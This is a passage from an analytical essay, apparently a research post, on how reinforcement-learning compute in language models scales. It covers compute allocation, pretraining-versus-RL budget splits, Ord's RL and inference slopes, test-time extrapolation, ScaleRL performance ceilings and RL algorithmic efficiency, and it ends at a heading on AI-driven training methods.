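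If a developer's final runs use 10% of its R&D compute and half of that goes to RL, then RL gets 5% and everything outside the final runs gets 90%. Moving half of that 90% to RL would raise RL's share to 50%, a tenfold increase with no new chips. At fourfold growth a year, an increase that large would otherwise take 20 months. The developer couldn't repeat the gain, because moving all the remaining experimental compute to RL would not even double it again. For a company whose final runs use a larger share of R&D compute, as MiniMax's do, the same kind of transfer would multiply RL compute by only 4.4.

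The price is slower progress in algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

With half the compute for experiments and the same labour, software progress falls to 0.5^0.45 = 0.73 of its former rate, a loss of 27%. The hypothetical developer whose models gain 2 points from each tenfold increase in RL and 4 points a year from algorithms and data would gain 2 points once but lose 1.1 points every year, leaving it worse off in less than two years. Moving only 20% of its R&D compute would work better. RL would grow fivefold, for a gain of 1.4 points, while the yearly loss would be 0.4 points, so the developer would be better off for about three years.

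The exponents in Greenblatt's model are rough, and the calculation ignores what researchers learn about RL from a large RL run. But other exponents should still give a one-off gain in exchange for a loss that accumulates. This trade-off makes sense for a developer that is about to release a model or is racing a competitor, but it makes much less sense as a way to keep progress fast for years.

Serving users is the other large use of compute. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. Suppose serving takes 30% of all compute and RL for final runs takes 3.5%. If the company cut serving by a third and gave the chips to RL, RL compute would nearly quadruple. But serving customers brings in the revenue that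 pays for the chips. If revenue also fell by a third, compute costs would rise from 58% of revenue to 87%, and the company would struggle to buy the next generation of hardware, so it would be cheaper to take the chips from experiments.

### Splitting a budget between pretraining and RL

Once a developer has decided how much compute a new model gets, it must still choose how to divide that compute between pretraining and post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studies this choice in chess, where both stages take little enough compute to run many times. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play, so that they would consider several continuations before moving. In the RL stage, the models attempted chess puzzles and earned a reward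 only if every move was correct.

From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the researchers fitted this formula for the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt:

score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀(RL compute) − 20)

Here L is the pretraining loss, and f(L) is the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The earlier examples treated it as a constant b, but in the chess experiments it was larger for models pretrained on more moves and slightly larger for bigger models. Models with lower pretraining loss also tended to score higher after RL, and almost always did after a lot of RL. More pretraining therefore raises both the score at a given amount of RL and the gain from adding more, so a developer that cuts pretraining deeply to free compute for RL also gets less out of the RL.

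For each combination of model size and total budget, the researchers tried 400 ways of dividing the budget and picked the one with the highest predicted score. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

A simplified version shows where such a number comes from. Suppose pretraining has log-linear returns as well, with a gain of a points per tenfold increase, and RL has a constant gain of b. The best split is the one at which an extra dollar buys the same improvement in either stage, which gives

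RL's share of spending = b / (a + b)

In the hypothetical example, a is 4 and b is 2, so RL should get a third of the money. That holds even if RL uses chips half as efficiently as pretraining, though RL's share of the FLOP then drops to a fifth. The budget doesn't appear in the formula, so a developer at the best split should grow both stages at the same rate as the total budget. RL can outgrow the budget only if its best share rises. This effect is small in the chess results, where the share rises from 20% to 28%. That makes RL compute 1.4 times as large as it would otherwise have been, equivalent to about three months of fourfold annual growth.

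The 28% is not a reliable guide for a leading model. The budgets in the search went up to only 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶. The formula also approximates an S-shaped curve with a straight line, and the fitted slopes flattened when strong models neared the top score on easy puzzles. The best split between pretraining and RL also depends on the goal. When the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL barely helped the larger ones, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

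The researchers also checked the two main patterns outside chess. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text, saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same kind of RL on maths problems. Versions with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. This makes it more plausible that pretraining and RL complement each other in leading models, but we can't work out the best split between them from this experiment because it used only one model size.

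The chess experiments don't account for a leading developer's ability to use the same base model for several releases, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Pretraining is then a one-time cost, and RL may be the most profitable way to spend the next dollar for a long time, until the expected gains from a new base model justify pretraining one.

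## How much capability does ten times more RL compute buy?

The value of more RL depends on the slope b, the number of points a model gains from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The values of b used so far have been hypothetical. The real value is hard to estimate because RL both improves a model's answers at a given length and lengthens its chains of thought. Only the longer chains increase the compute needed for each answer.

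### Better thinking and longer thinking

Ord separated the two gains by comparing two Claude models. Sonnet 3.6, the nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is not a reasoning model. Sonnet 3.7 is Anthropic's first reasoning model, and Anthropic probably made it by giving Sonnet 3.6 more RL. Users can limit how long Sonnet 3.7 thinks, so its scores form a curve against the number of tokens. Sonnet 3.6 is a single point slightly below that curve. The vertical distance from the point to the curve is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer thinking, with chains of thought up to about 30 times as long.

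The table gives Ord's results in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 | 15 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems for AIME) | 4 | 45 |

Longer thinking accounts for between 63% and 92% of the total.

The data came from Epoch AI, which had itself found that the gain from reasoning split roughly evenly between training and extended thinking. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much extra pretraining would have produced the same score. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with different amounts of pretraining compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. Reasoning improved scores about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute,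 though the estimates for Claude ranged from 1 to 100 times. Sonnet 3.7 achieved about half of the gain with extended thinking switched off, so Epoch AI attributed that half to training.

Even with extended thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6. On a benchmark where ten times as many tokens add 30 points, that extra length alone adds 9 to 14 points. Ord's comparison removes this effect, so it better measures what RL adds at equal length. Both analyses assume that Sonnet 3.7 is essentially Sonnet 3.6 with reasoning training. If Anthropic also improved the model in other ways, RL's share of the gain at equal length is even smaller.

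### What OpenAI's charts show

The Claude comparison covers only the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. To see how accuracy changes as RL compute grows, Ord used two charts from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement of o1. One plots o1's accuracy on AIME against RL compute, and the other against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100.

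Increasing inference compute 100 times raises the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Increasing RL compute 100 times raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. The chart from o3's launch gives nearly the same slope over a longer range. Across four orders of magnitude of RL compute, the score rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. In the middle of the range, then,

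gain in points ≈ 15 × log₁₀(increase in RL compute) + 30 × log₁₀(increase in tokens)

By this formula, ten times as much RL has the same effect as using √10 (about 3.2) times as many tokens. That matches the threefold gap in tokens between o1 and o3. A similar gap appears between o3 and GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, but Ord inferred GPT-5's tenfold increase in RL from that gap, so it can't also confirm the formula.

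The inference slope has broader support than the RL slope. Sonnet 3.7 shows a similar inference slope on AIME practice problems, as do many of OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Some other combinations of model and benchmark level off early or improve more slowly. The RL slope comes from one company's models on one maths competition. Ord argues that other developers can't be doing much better, since their models are about as good as OpenAI's, but this is indirect evidence at best.

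Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the charts have few data points and that OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes. The missing numbers are a less serious problem, because a later version of the o1 charts includes relative compute figures that confirm the factor of 100. The more important objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when RL was such a small part of total compute.

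Adding the formula's two terms may also count some of the gain twice. The RL chart doesn't show how long o1's attempts were at each stage of training. If they got longer, some of the 15 points came from longer thinking, which the formula already counts separately. The comparison of o1 and o3 avoids this problem because it is based on how many tokens each model needs for the same score. But o3 may also have benefited from better training data or a better base model. Epoch AI thought it very possible that o3 started from GPT-4.1, although Kourabi and Patel later reported that both models used GPT-4o.

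### Why would the RL line be shallower?

Ord connects the poor returns to how little a model learns from each FLOP of RL. A long attempt may produce a single score at the end, whereas pretraining offers something to learn at every token. He estimates that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP from RL as from pretraining. This helps explain why RL needs so much compute, but it would make the line shallower only if the disadvantage grew as RL scaled up. If every level of skill took 10,000 times as much compute, the line would move four orders of magnitude to the right and stay just as steep.

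Longer attempts could make capability rise more slowly with compute than with training steps. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the average attempt grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so a hundred times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. A model that gained 30 points from each tenfold increase in steps would then gain only 15 from each tenfold increase in compute.

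This may explain the factor of two, but nobody has shown that it applies to o1. If it does, the slope depends partly on how developers run RL. They could make it steeper by fixing the length of attempts, but the model would then get no practice at thinking for longer.

### When is RL cheaper than longer thinking?

Early RL was good value even though capability rose slowly with RL compute. In Ord's illustrative figures for o1 and o3, using ten times as much RL raised the total training cost by only about 9%. Getting the same improvement without more RL would have required three times as many tokens in every answer.

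For a while after RL catches up with pretraining, scaling RL can still take less compute than making answers longer. The company from the previous section uses 30% of its compute to serve users and 3.5% for RL in final training runs. Ten times as much RL would take another 31.5% of its current compute, while tripling the tokens in every answer would take another 60%. The company should therefore prefer more RL, provided that the slope still holds and it can get the chips.

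The next tenfold increase in RL compute would take another 315% of the company's current compute, while tripling the tokens would still take only 60%. This fits Ord's expectation of "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5 before further RL scaling requires much more total compute. A company that reserves longer thinking for hard questions would reach the crossover sooner, since it wouldn't have to triple the tokens for every answer.

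### A million times more RL for one GPT-sized jump

Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow 1,000,000-fold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, though he calls this an educated guess. The estimate has three steps, each supported by weaker evidence than the last.

| Link | Size of increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute per GPT generation | 100 times | Approximate history from GPT-1 to GPT-4 |
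| Inference compute for the same gain | 1,000 times | Two earlier estimates, one from models that play board games |
| RL compute for the same gain | 1,000,000 times | Slopes measured on AIME, extended to six orders of magnitude |

The comparison between RL and inference was measured only on AIME, over two to four orders of magnitude. Ord has to assume that the same ratio holds over six orders of magnitude and on the wide range of tasks that separate one GPT generation from the next. He also assumes that the exchange rate between training and inference found in earlier studies applies to reasoning models.

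Small changes in these assumptions make an enormous difference, because the calculation multiplies orders of magnitude:

2 orders of pretraining × 1.5 × 2 = 6 orders of RL

If one order of magnitude of pretraining compute is worth one of inference compute instead of 1.5, the required increase in RL compute falls from 1,000,000-fold to 10,000-fold. If better methods make the RL line as steep as the inference line, it falls to 1,000-fold. With both changes it is 100-fold, the same as for pretraining. The evidence doesn't rule out any of these figures, so the million-fold estimate should be taken to mean only that RL probably needs a far larger increase than pretraining would.

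Ord's conversion from tokens to pretraining passes one rough check. It implies that using 30 times as many tokens is worth about ten times as much pretraining, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate for the early reasoning models. This match is limited evidence, because Epoch AI's figure also includes the gain RL gives when responses are the same length, and it could easily be several times too high or too low.

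Taken at face value, the chain also suggests how to divide a training budget. One order of magnitude more pretraining compute is worth three orders of magnitude more RL compute, so the pretraining slope a is three times the RL slope b. The formula b / (a + b) then gives RL a quarter of the spending, close to the 20–28% found in the chess experiments. The match is probably a coincidence, because the two methods are so different. But the calculation shows that RL can merit a large share of the budget even when its returns are poor.

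To illustrate a millionfold increase in RL compute, Ord imagines replacing every GPU in the data centre that trained Grok 4 with five data centres of the same size. If total training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, that increase would take ten years, while a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a little over three. But Ord also estimates that RL compute had already grown a million times by November 2025, while total training cost at most doubled. By his own conversion, RL had therefore delivered about one GPT-sized jump for little extra money. He argues that developers can't do this again at such a low cost, which is compatible with RL having been extremely useful.

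### What the slope means per year

At 15 points per tenfold increase, growth in RL compute adds 45 points a year at the early pace of three orders of magnitude a year, and 9 points a year at the later pace of 0.6 orders of magnitude. These figures are for a fixed number of tokens and exclude gains from better methods.

They also apply only in the middle of the range, because scores near 0% or 100% change little even when the underlying skill is improving steadily. A model at 80% has no room for another 45 points, and a model near 0% may be improving at the steps of a problem long before it gets any final answers right.

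An S-shaped curve like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index handles this better. At 20% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 1 to 4, and at 80% they are 4 to 1. The odds therefore rise sixteenfold over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, or double with each tenfold increase. The o3 chart fits this almost as well, with the odds rising by a factor of 2.1 for each tenfold increase. The table applies the rule to a year of RL growth at each rate.

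| Score at start of year | After RL grows 1,000 times | After RL grows 4 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 3% |
| 20% | 67% | 28% |
| 50% | 89% | 60% |
| 90% | 99% | 93% |

A model that starts the year at 90% gains 9 points at the fast rate and 3 at the slow one. Someone watching only that benchmark would underestimate the slowdown in absolute terms, and might also see progress tail off while RL was still growing quickly, because the test had become too easy. The index avoids much of this problem by measuring capability along the horizontal axis of the curve, where each tenfold increase covers the same distance.

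The 15 points don't carry over to every test either, because maths suits RL unusually well. Epoch AI found almost no benefit from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks it compared, and very little on GeoBench, where models guess where a photo was taken.

### Could the base model have used the extra tokens?

Ord's division of the gains between RL and longer thinking depends on which he adds first. On AIME practice problems, he first adds RL to Sonnet 3.6 while keeping the length of its reasoning the same, which gains 4 points, and then lets it think for longer, which gains 45. If he had added longer thinking first, and Sonnet 3.6 without the RL had gained nothing from reasoning 30 times as long, longer thinking would have added 0 points and RL all 49.

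Nobody in this dispute has measured what Sonnet 3.6 would have scored with that many tokens, so the true figure could lie anywhere in between. But Ord himself says that RL made it possible to use longer reasoning chains productively, so the 45 points can't be credited to RL or inference alone.

The right order depends on the question. Ord's order is right for a company working out the cost of serving users, because most of the improvement disappears if the model has to answer briefly. The reverse order may be more useful for forecasting what happens when RL slows. If models need more RL before they can use longer chains of thought, slower RL growth also delays the gains from longer thinking. Progress could then slow by more than the estimated fall from 45 points a year to 9.

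Some gains from RL have no equivalent in inference compute. Epoch AI points out that RL lets models do things that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute, including many of METR's tasks. If one model levels off at 70% on a test however long it thinks, and its successor reaches 85%, no increase in the first model's tokens can match the second model's extra RL. In July, METR (2026) also saw some reason to think that new models typically make the most difference at high spending, where they reach scores that were almost impossible for earlier models at any price. Ord's comparisons of token counts leave out such gains because they cover only scores that both models can reach.

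Epoch AI still accepts much of Ord's argument. When more inference compute can solve a task, using it often seems more efficient than doing more RL. Harder tasks also tend to need more steps, and RL doesn't seem to let a model do many more steps per token. Even if RL teaches a model to complete a large software project, the model still has to write the code, run it and fix what fails, which may take a lot of inference compute.

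### Do the extra tokens stay expensive?

Ord treats longer thinking as a lasting cost, since developers can't spread it over more users as they can with the cost of training. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any given level of capability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell by a factor of about three in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten a year across benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and software engineering.

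At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI warns that the trend may overstate the abilities of small models that imitate larger ones, because these often do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as agents.

Putting this trend straight into Ord's formula would count some gains twice. Costs fall partly because newer models are better and need fewer tokens, and more RL is one reason they are better. If costs fall five to ten times a year, developers could use five to ten times as many tokens on the same budget, which would add 21 to 30 points by the formula. If the only improvement were that a dollar bought 30% more computing each year, the extra tokens would add about 3 points. The true figure would be somewhere above that, because developers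 also find cheaper ways to run the same model.

Falling costs are a good reason to expect that today's best capabilities won't stay expensive. They are less relevant to the pace of progress at the frontier, because the first model to reach a new level has to be paid for at the first year's price, before costs fall.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the price of using AI for a task should be compared with the cost of having a person do the same task. Say a person charges $100 an hour, and a model does a one-hour task for $5. A later model does a ten-hour task for $50. It uses ten times as much compute, but in both cases the AI costs 5% as much as the person. If progress continued like this, AI would remain just as affordable relative to human work.

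Spending $50 on the original one-hour task, by contrast, would bring the AI's cost to half the person's, and one more doubling would remove its cost advantage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of the human cost. It suspected that most progress in 2025 came instead from models completing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. The curves it used to illustrate this were made up, so the distinction is better supported than the claim about 2025. A simple first test of the claim would be to compare how fast inference costs and time horizons double on METR's tasks.

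Ord's results on AIME maths problems can't show whether longer time horizons have come at a rising cost relative to human labour. AIME problems haven't become larger, so a model that uses 30 times as many tokens on them is using more tokens per unit of work. On software tasks that take people many hours, many of the extra tokens are needed because there is more work to do.

### Thinking for longer than in training

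A model may or may not keep improving when it thinks for longer than it did during RL. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, James Tillman (2026) distinguishes two cases for a model whose training attempts ran to at most 100,000 tokens. In the first, the model improves as it thinks for up to 100,000 tokens, and further thinking doesn't help. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, it keeps improving at a million tokens or more.

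The maximum length is a poor dividing line in practice, since a single enormous training task could raise it without teaching the model much. Tillman therefore sets the limit N so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that use no more than N each. He then describes extrapolation by its ceiling, the multiple of N at which improvement stops, and its slope, p. If f is the curve that fits the model's performance below N, then its performance at some larger amount of compute C is

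performance = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

The old trend continues if p is 1, while performance stays where it was at N if p is 0. For example, a model might score 40% at its training limit, having gained 30 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. With ten times as many tokens, it would reach 70% if p is 1 and 55% if p is a half, but would stay at 40% if p is 0.

Early reasoning models seem to have gained almost nothing from reasoning past the token budgets they were trained with. *e3* (2025) tested open models on AIME 2025 with up to 32,000 tokens, about one and a half to two times their training budgets. Their scores barely rose between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, while at Ord's inference slope that doubling would have added 9 points. Tillman thinks o1 and R1 had the same limitation.

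Later methods can do better. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), the model repeatedly summarises its reasoning and continues from the summary, instead of extending a single chain of thought. With this method, models kept improving at total lengths ten times those used in training. Tillman believes leading developers began to master extrapolation only within the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. It should be easiest in areas such as maths and cybersecurity, where a model can tell whether it is making progress.

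If models can't make good use of chains of thought longer than those they trained on, longer thinking isn't a source of progress independent of RL scaling. To get useful chains ten times as long, a developer must train on attempts ten times as long, each of which takes at least ten times as much compute. If RL compute grows fourfold a year and the number of attempts stays the same, their length can grow at most fourfold a year. Ord expects most of the remaining progress to come from inference once RL becomes too expensive to scale. In this case that can't last long, because slower growth in RL compute also limits how quickly useful chains can lengthen.

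With extrapolation, a developer can get more capability without further training by letting the model use more tokens. At a slope of one half, each tenfold increase in tokens beyond the training limit adds 15 points, as much as a tenfold increase in RL. Using 1,000 times as many tokens would add 45 points, as much as a year of RL growth at the early pace, if the score stayed in the middle of the curve and the model didn't hit its ceiling. A $1 task would cost $1,000. Few people would pay that for routine work, but many would to get an important proof or find a serious security flaw. The most impressive results could therefore keep improving quickly while everyday use improves more slowly.

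Extrapolation would also change the value of RL. If a little extra training raised p from 0 to 0.5, the model would gain 45 points at 1,000 times its training length, even if its scores at ordinary lengths hardly changed. Ord's exchange rate of ten times more RL for three times more tokens wouldn't capture this, because he measured it on models that probably couldn't extrapolate much. Outsiders would struggle to measure the effect in newer models, since developers don't publish how much compute they use per task in training.

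## Can better RL algorithms make up for slower compute growth?

A better RL method lets a developer reach the same score with less compute, which has much the same effect as having more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore defines

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a new method needs a third of the compute, a developer that adopts it and keeps spending the same amount triples its effective compute.

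Suppose RL compute grows fourfold a year after the catch-up point, while RL methods become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude instead of the 0.6 from compute growth alone. A tenfold increase takes 11 months instead of 20, and at Ord's slope RL adds 16 points a year instead of 9.

This is still far from the early pace. If compute grows fourfold a year, RL methods would have to become 250 times as efficient every year for effective compute to grow by three orders of magnitude annually. RL methods were presumably improving during the fast period too. If they were already becoming three times as efficient each year, effective compute was growing by 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, and that growth would slow to 1.1. Steady algorithmic progress therefore reduces the slowdown, but only much faster progress could cancel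 it.

### Why efficiency stops helping near a ceiling

This arithmetic assumes that extra effective compute is always useful. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, suggests that it isn't. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most of them, a model with 8 billion parameters practised on about 53,000 maths problems, and the researchers regularly tested it on 1,000 others. They found that its pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

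pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute so far and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B is the efficiency exponent, which sets how steeply the curve climbs. A, B and C_mid all depend on the model, the training problems and the method.

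The researchers combined the best methods they tested into a recipe called ScaleRL, which had a B of 1.92 in the standard setup. The table uses that value to show how much a method three times as efficient would help at different points on the curve, assuming it cuts C_mid to a third and leaves the ceiling unchanged.

| RL compute so far | Share of possible gain | Share with the better method |
|---|---|---|
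| One third of C_mid | 11% | 50% |
| C_mid | 50% | 89% |
| 3 times C_mid | 89% | 99% |
| 10 times C_mid | 99% | Almost 100% |

An efficiency improvement helps a lot at the start but hardly at all near the ceiling. To make much more progress at that point, a developer has to raise the ceiling itself, A, which greater efficiency cannot do.

### What raised the ceiling?

One of the largest gains came from fixing a numerical error. In these experiments, some chips generated the attempts while others updated the parameters. The two groups ran slightly different code, so they computed slightly different probabilities for each token. RL updates depend on the ratio between those probabilities, so they are sensitive to small errors. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

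Changing the loss, the formula that turns scores into parameter updates, also raised the ceiling substantially, as did scaling up parts of the setup. Allowing attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised ScaleRL's ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, and larger batches raised it by the same amount. With a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, the ceiling reached 0.71. Scout overtook the smaller model using a sixth as much RL compute.

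Other choices, such as how to average the loss over attempts and how to normalise the scores, mainly affected how quickly the model improved. Sending updated parameters immediately to the chips that generate attempts, instead of alternating between generating and updating, reduced idle time, so the model approached a similar ceiling with much less compute.

But the same change can raise the ceiling in one recipe and only affect speed in another. When Khatri and colleagues started from ScaleRL and undid one choice at a time, every version had nearly the same ceiling. Even removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Some apparent ceilings may therefore come from faults in a particular recipe that developers can fix in several ways, which is some reason to hope that better algorithms can sustain progress from RL.

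### How far ahead can the curve predict?

The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, as many as DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, though on newer chips. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of the run, which gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half followed the prediction closely. When they fitted a power law, the usual curve for pretraining, to the same data, it did much worse and predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

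However, this was a fairly easy test for the S-shaped curve. According to the curve's parameters, the model had already made 93% of its possible gain by the halfway point, so the second half could add at most about 3 percentage points.

A 2026 retest by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave mixed results. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps and fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on maths and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for maths tests but less so for coding and planning.

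The middle of an S-shaped curve looks straight on a logarithmic axis, so steady gains don't rule out a ceiling. This applies to OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, and to Meta's report of log-linear gains in training scores for its 2026 model Muse Spark, which Cheng and colleagues cite. Neither Khatri's team nor Cheng's predicted results at more than about three times the compute used for fitting, but forecasting how long RL scaling can keep progress fast requires extrapolating compute by a factor of ten or more.

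### Does RL add abilities or only reliability?

The base model may also limit what RL can achieve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL using pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. RL raised pass@1, but when N was large, the base models did as well or better. This suggested that RL mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

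A hypothetical test with two problems shows how both results can occur together. The base model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and the other on 0.5%. Its average score with one attempt is about 15%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem, it almost certainly solves both. RL then raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average score with one attempt triples to 45%, but the model now solves only one of the two problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each.

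*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, reported the opposite after longer training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and found that it used solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

Cheng and colleagues found that RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, maths training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The training mix also affected the results. On a set of programming contest problems, training on maths alone and training on maths and code moved pass@1024 in opposite directions.

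They also compared the strategies each model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers. That is weak evidence of new abilities, because a strategy the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. In one example, the RL model used binary search where the base model had compared every pair, but the base model had used binary search on another question.

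Standard RL struggles with problems far beyond the base model's ability. The usual methods compare a group of attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when they all fail. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each group has 16, only about 1.6% of groups include a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order such as easy to hard, can get past this limit. If practice on easier problems raised the success rate to one in 100, about 15% of groups would include a success.

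The distinction between ability and reliability matters less for forecasting than the dispute suggests. If a model has to get all 50 steps of a task right, raising its reliability per step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of finishing from about 0.5% to about 60%. So even if RL teaches the model no new steps, it can let the model do a task that it almost always failed before.

If RL mostly reweights what the base model can already do, more efficient RL will use up the gains from reweighting sooner, and developers will need better base models to continue. That fits the chess experiments described earlier, in which more pretraining increased the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. However, the direct evidence on whether RL creates new abilities comes from small models and short runs, so it can't show how close leading models are to such a limit.

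### How fast are RL methods improving?

The best-known measurement is Ho and Berg's 2025 estimate for Epoch AI, described earlier, that reasoning models brought a tenfold gain. For o1 on GPQA Diamond, they estimated a ninefold gain, although o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. On the tests they used, reasoning models were plausibly a bigger advance than the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

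This estimate compares models with and without reasoning training, so it measures only the one-time gain from adding that training. It can't show whether RL methods in 2026 were twice or ten times as efficient as those of 2025.

Anson Ho's best guess, in a later Epoch AI review of software progress, is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. This estimate covers pretraining and post-training together, and includes better data as well as better algorithms. Ho found too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a separate trend for it. The review's list of post-training estimates has only one yearly figure, an informal guess of threefold by Anthropic with no stated reasoning. The threefold gain in the illustration above has no better support than that guess.

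If RL methods happened to improve within Ho's range, effective RL compute would grow as follows.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth in effective RL compute | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 20 months |
| 2 times | 8 times | 13 months |
| 10 times | 40 times | 7.5 months |
| 50 times | 200 times | 5 months |

Even the top of the range is slightly below the early pace of RL compute growth. Ho's figure may also overstate what frontier developers can gain, because some of the savings may come from training small models on the answers of larger ones. Epoch AI argued in reply to Ord that RL had probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, largely through better and more varied tasks, but did not give a rate.

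### Improvements that only pay off at scale

Slower compute growth could also slow algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls improvements "scale-dependent" if their advantage over earlier algorithms grows with compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory and matters much more in large models than in small ones. Layer normalisation, by contrast, helps models of all sizes.

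Improvements whose benefits grow with scale may account for most of the past progress in pretraining. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the innovations it tested had small benefits that didn't grow with scale, and together gave less than a tenfold gain. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design rose from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. A simple extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP gives more than 20,000 times, but the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of that scale.

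Some of ScaleRL's improvements behave similarly. Allowing longer attempts raised the performance ceiling but increased C_mid from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. Larger batches had almost the same effect. A researcher with a small budget would have rejected both changes because they made the model learn more slowly at first.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers whether AI could rapidly improve its own software while hardware stays almost fixed, and expects the drag from this effect to be small. In Davidson's made-up example, a company trains a model in 2026 with three times the compute of its 2025 model, and the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 level of compute, they are still 2.5 times as efficient. Companies that compare algorithms every year or so would therefore overestimate progress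 only slightly.

That reassurance may not apply to early RL. Compute grew only threefold between the models in Davidson's example, while early RL compute grew at a pace of a thousandfold a year. Efficiency gains from that period could have depended much more on scale, so developers may not be able to repeat them when RL compute grows fourfold a year.

### Can AI find better training methods?

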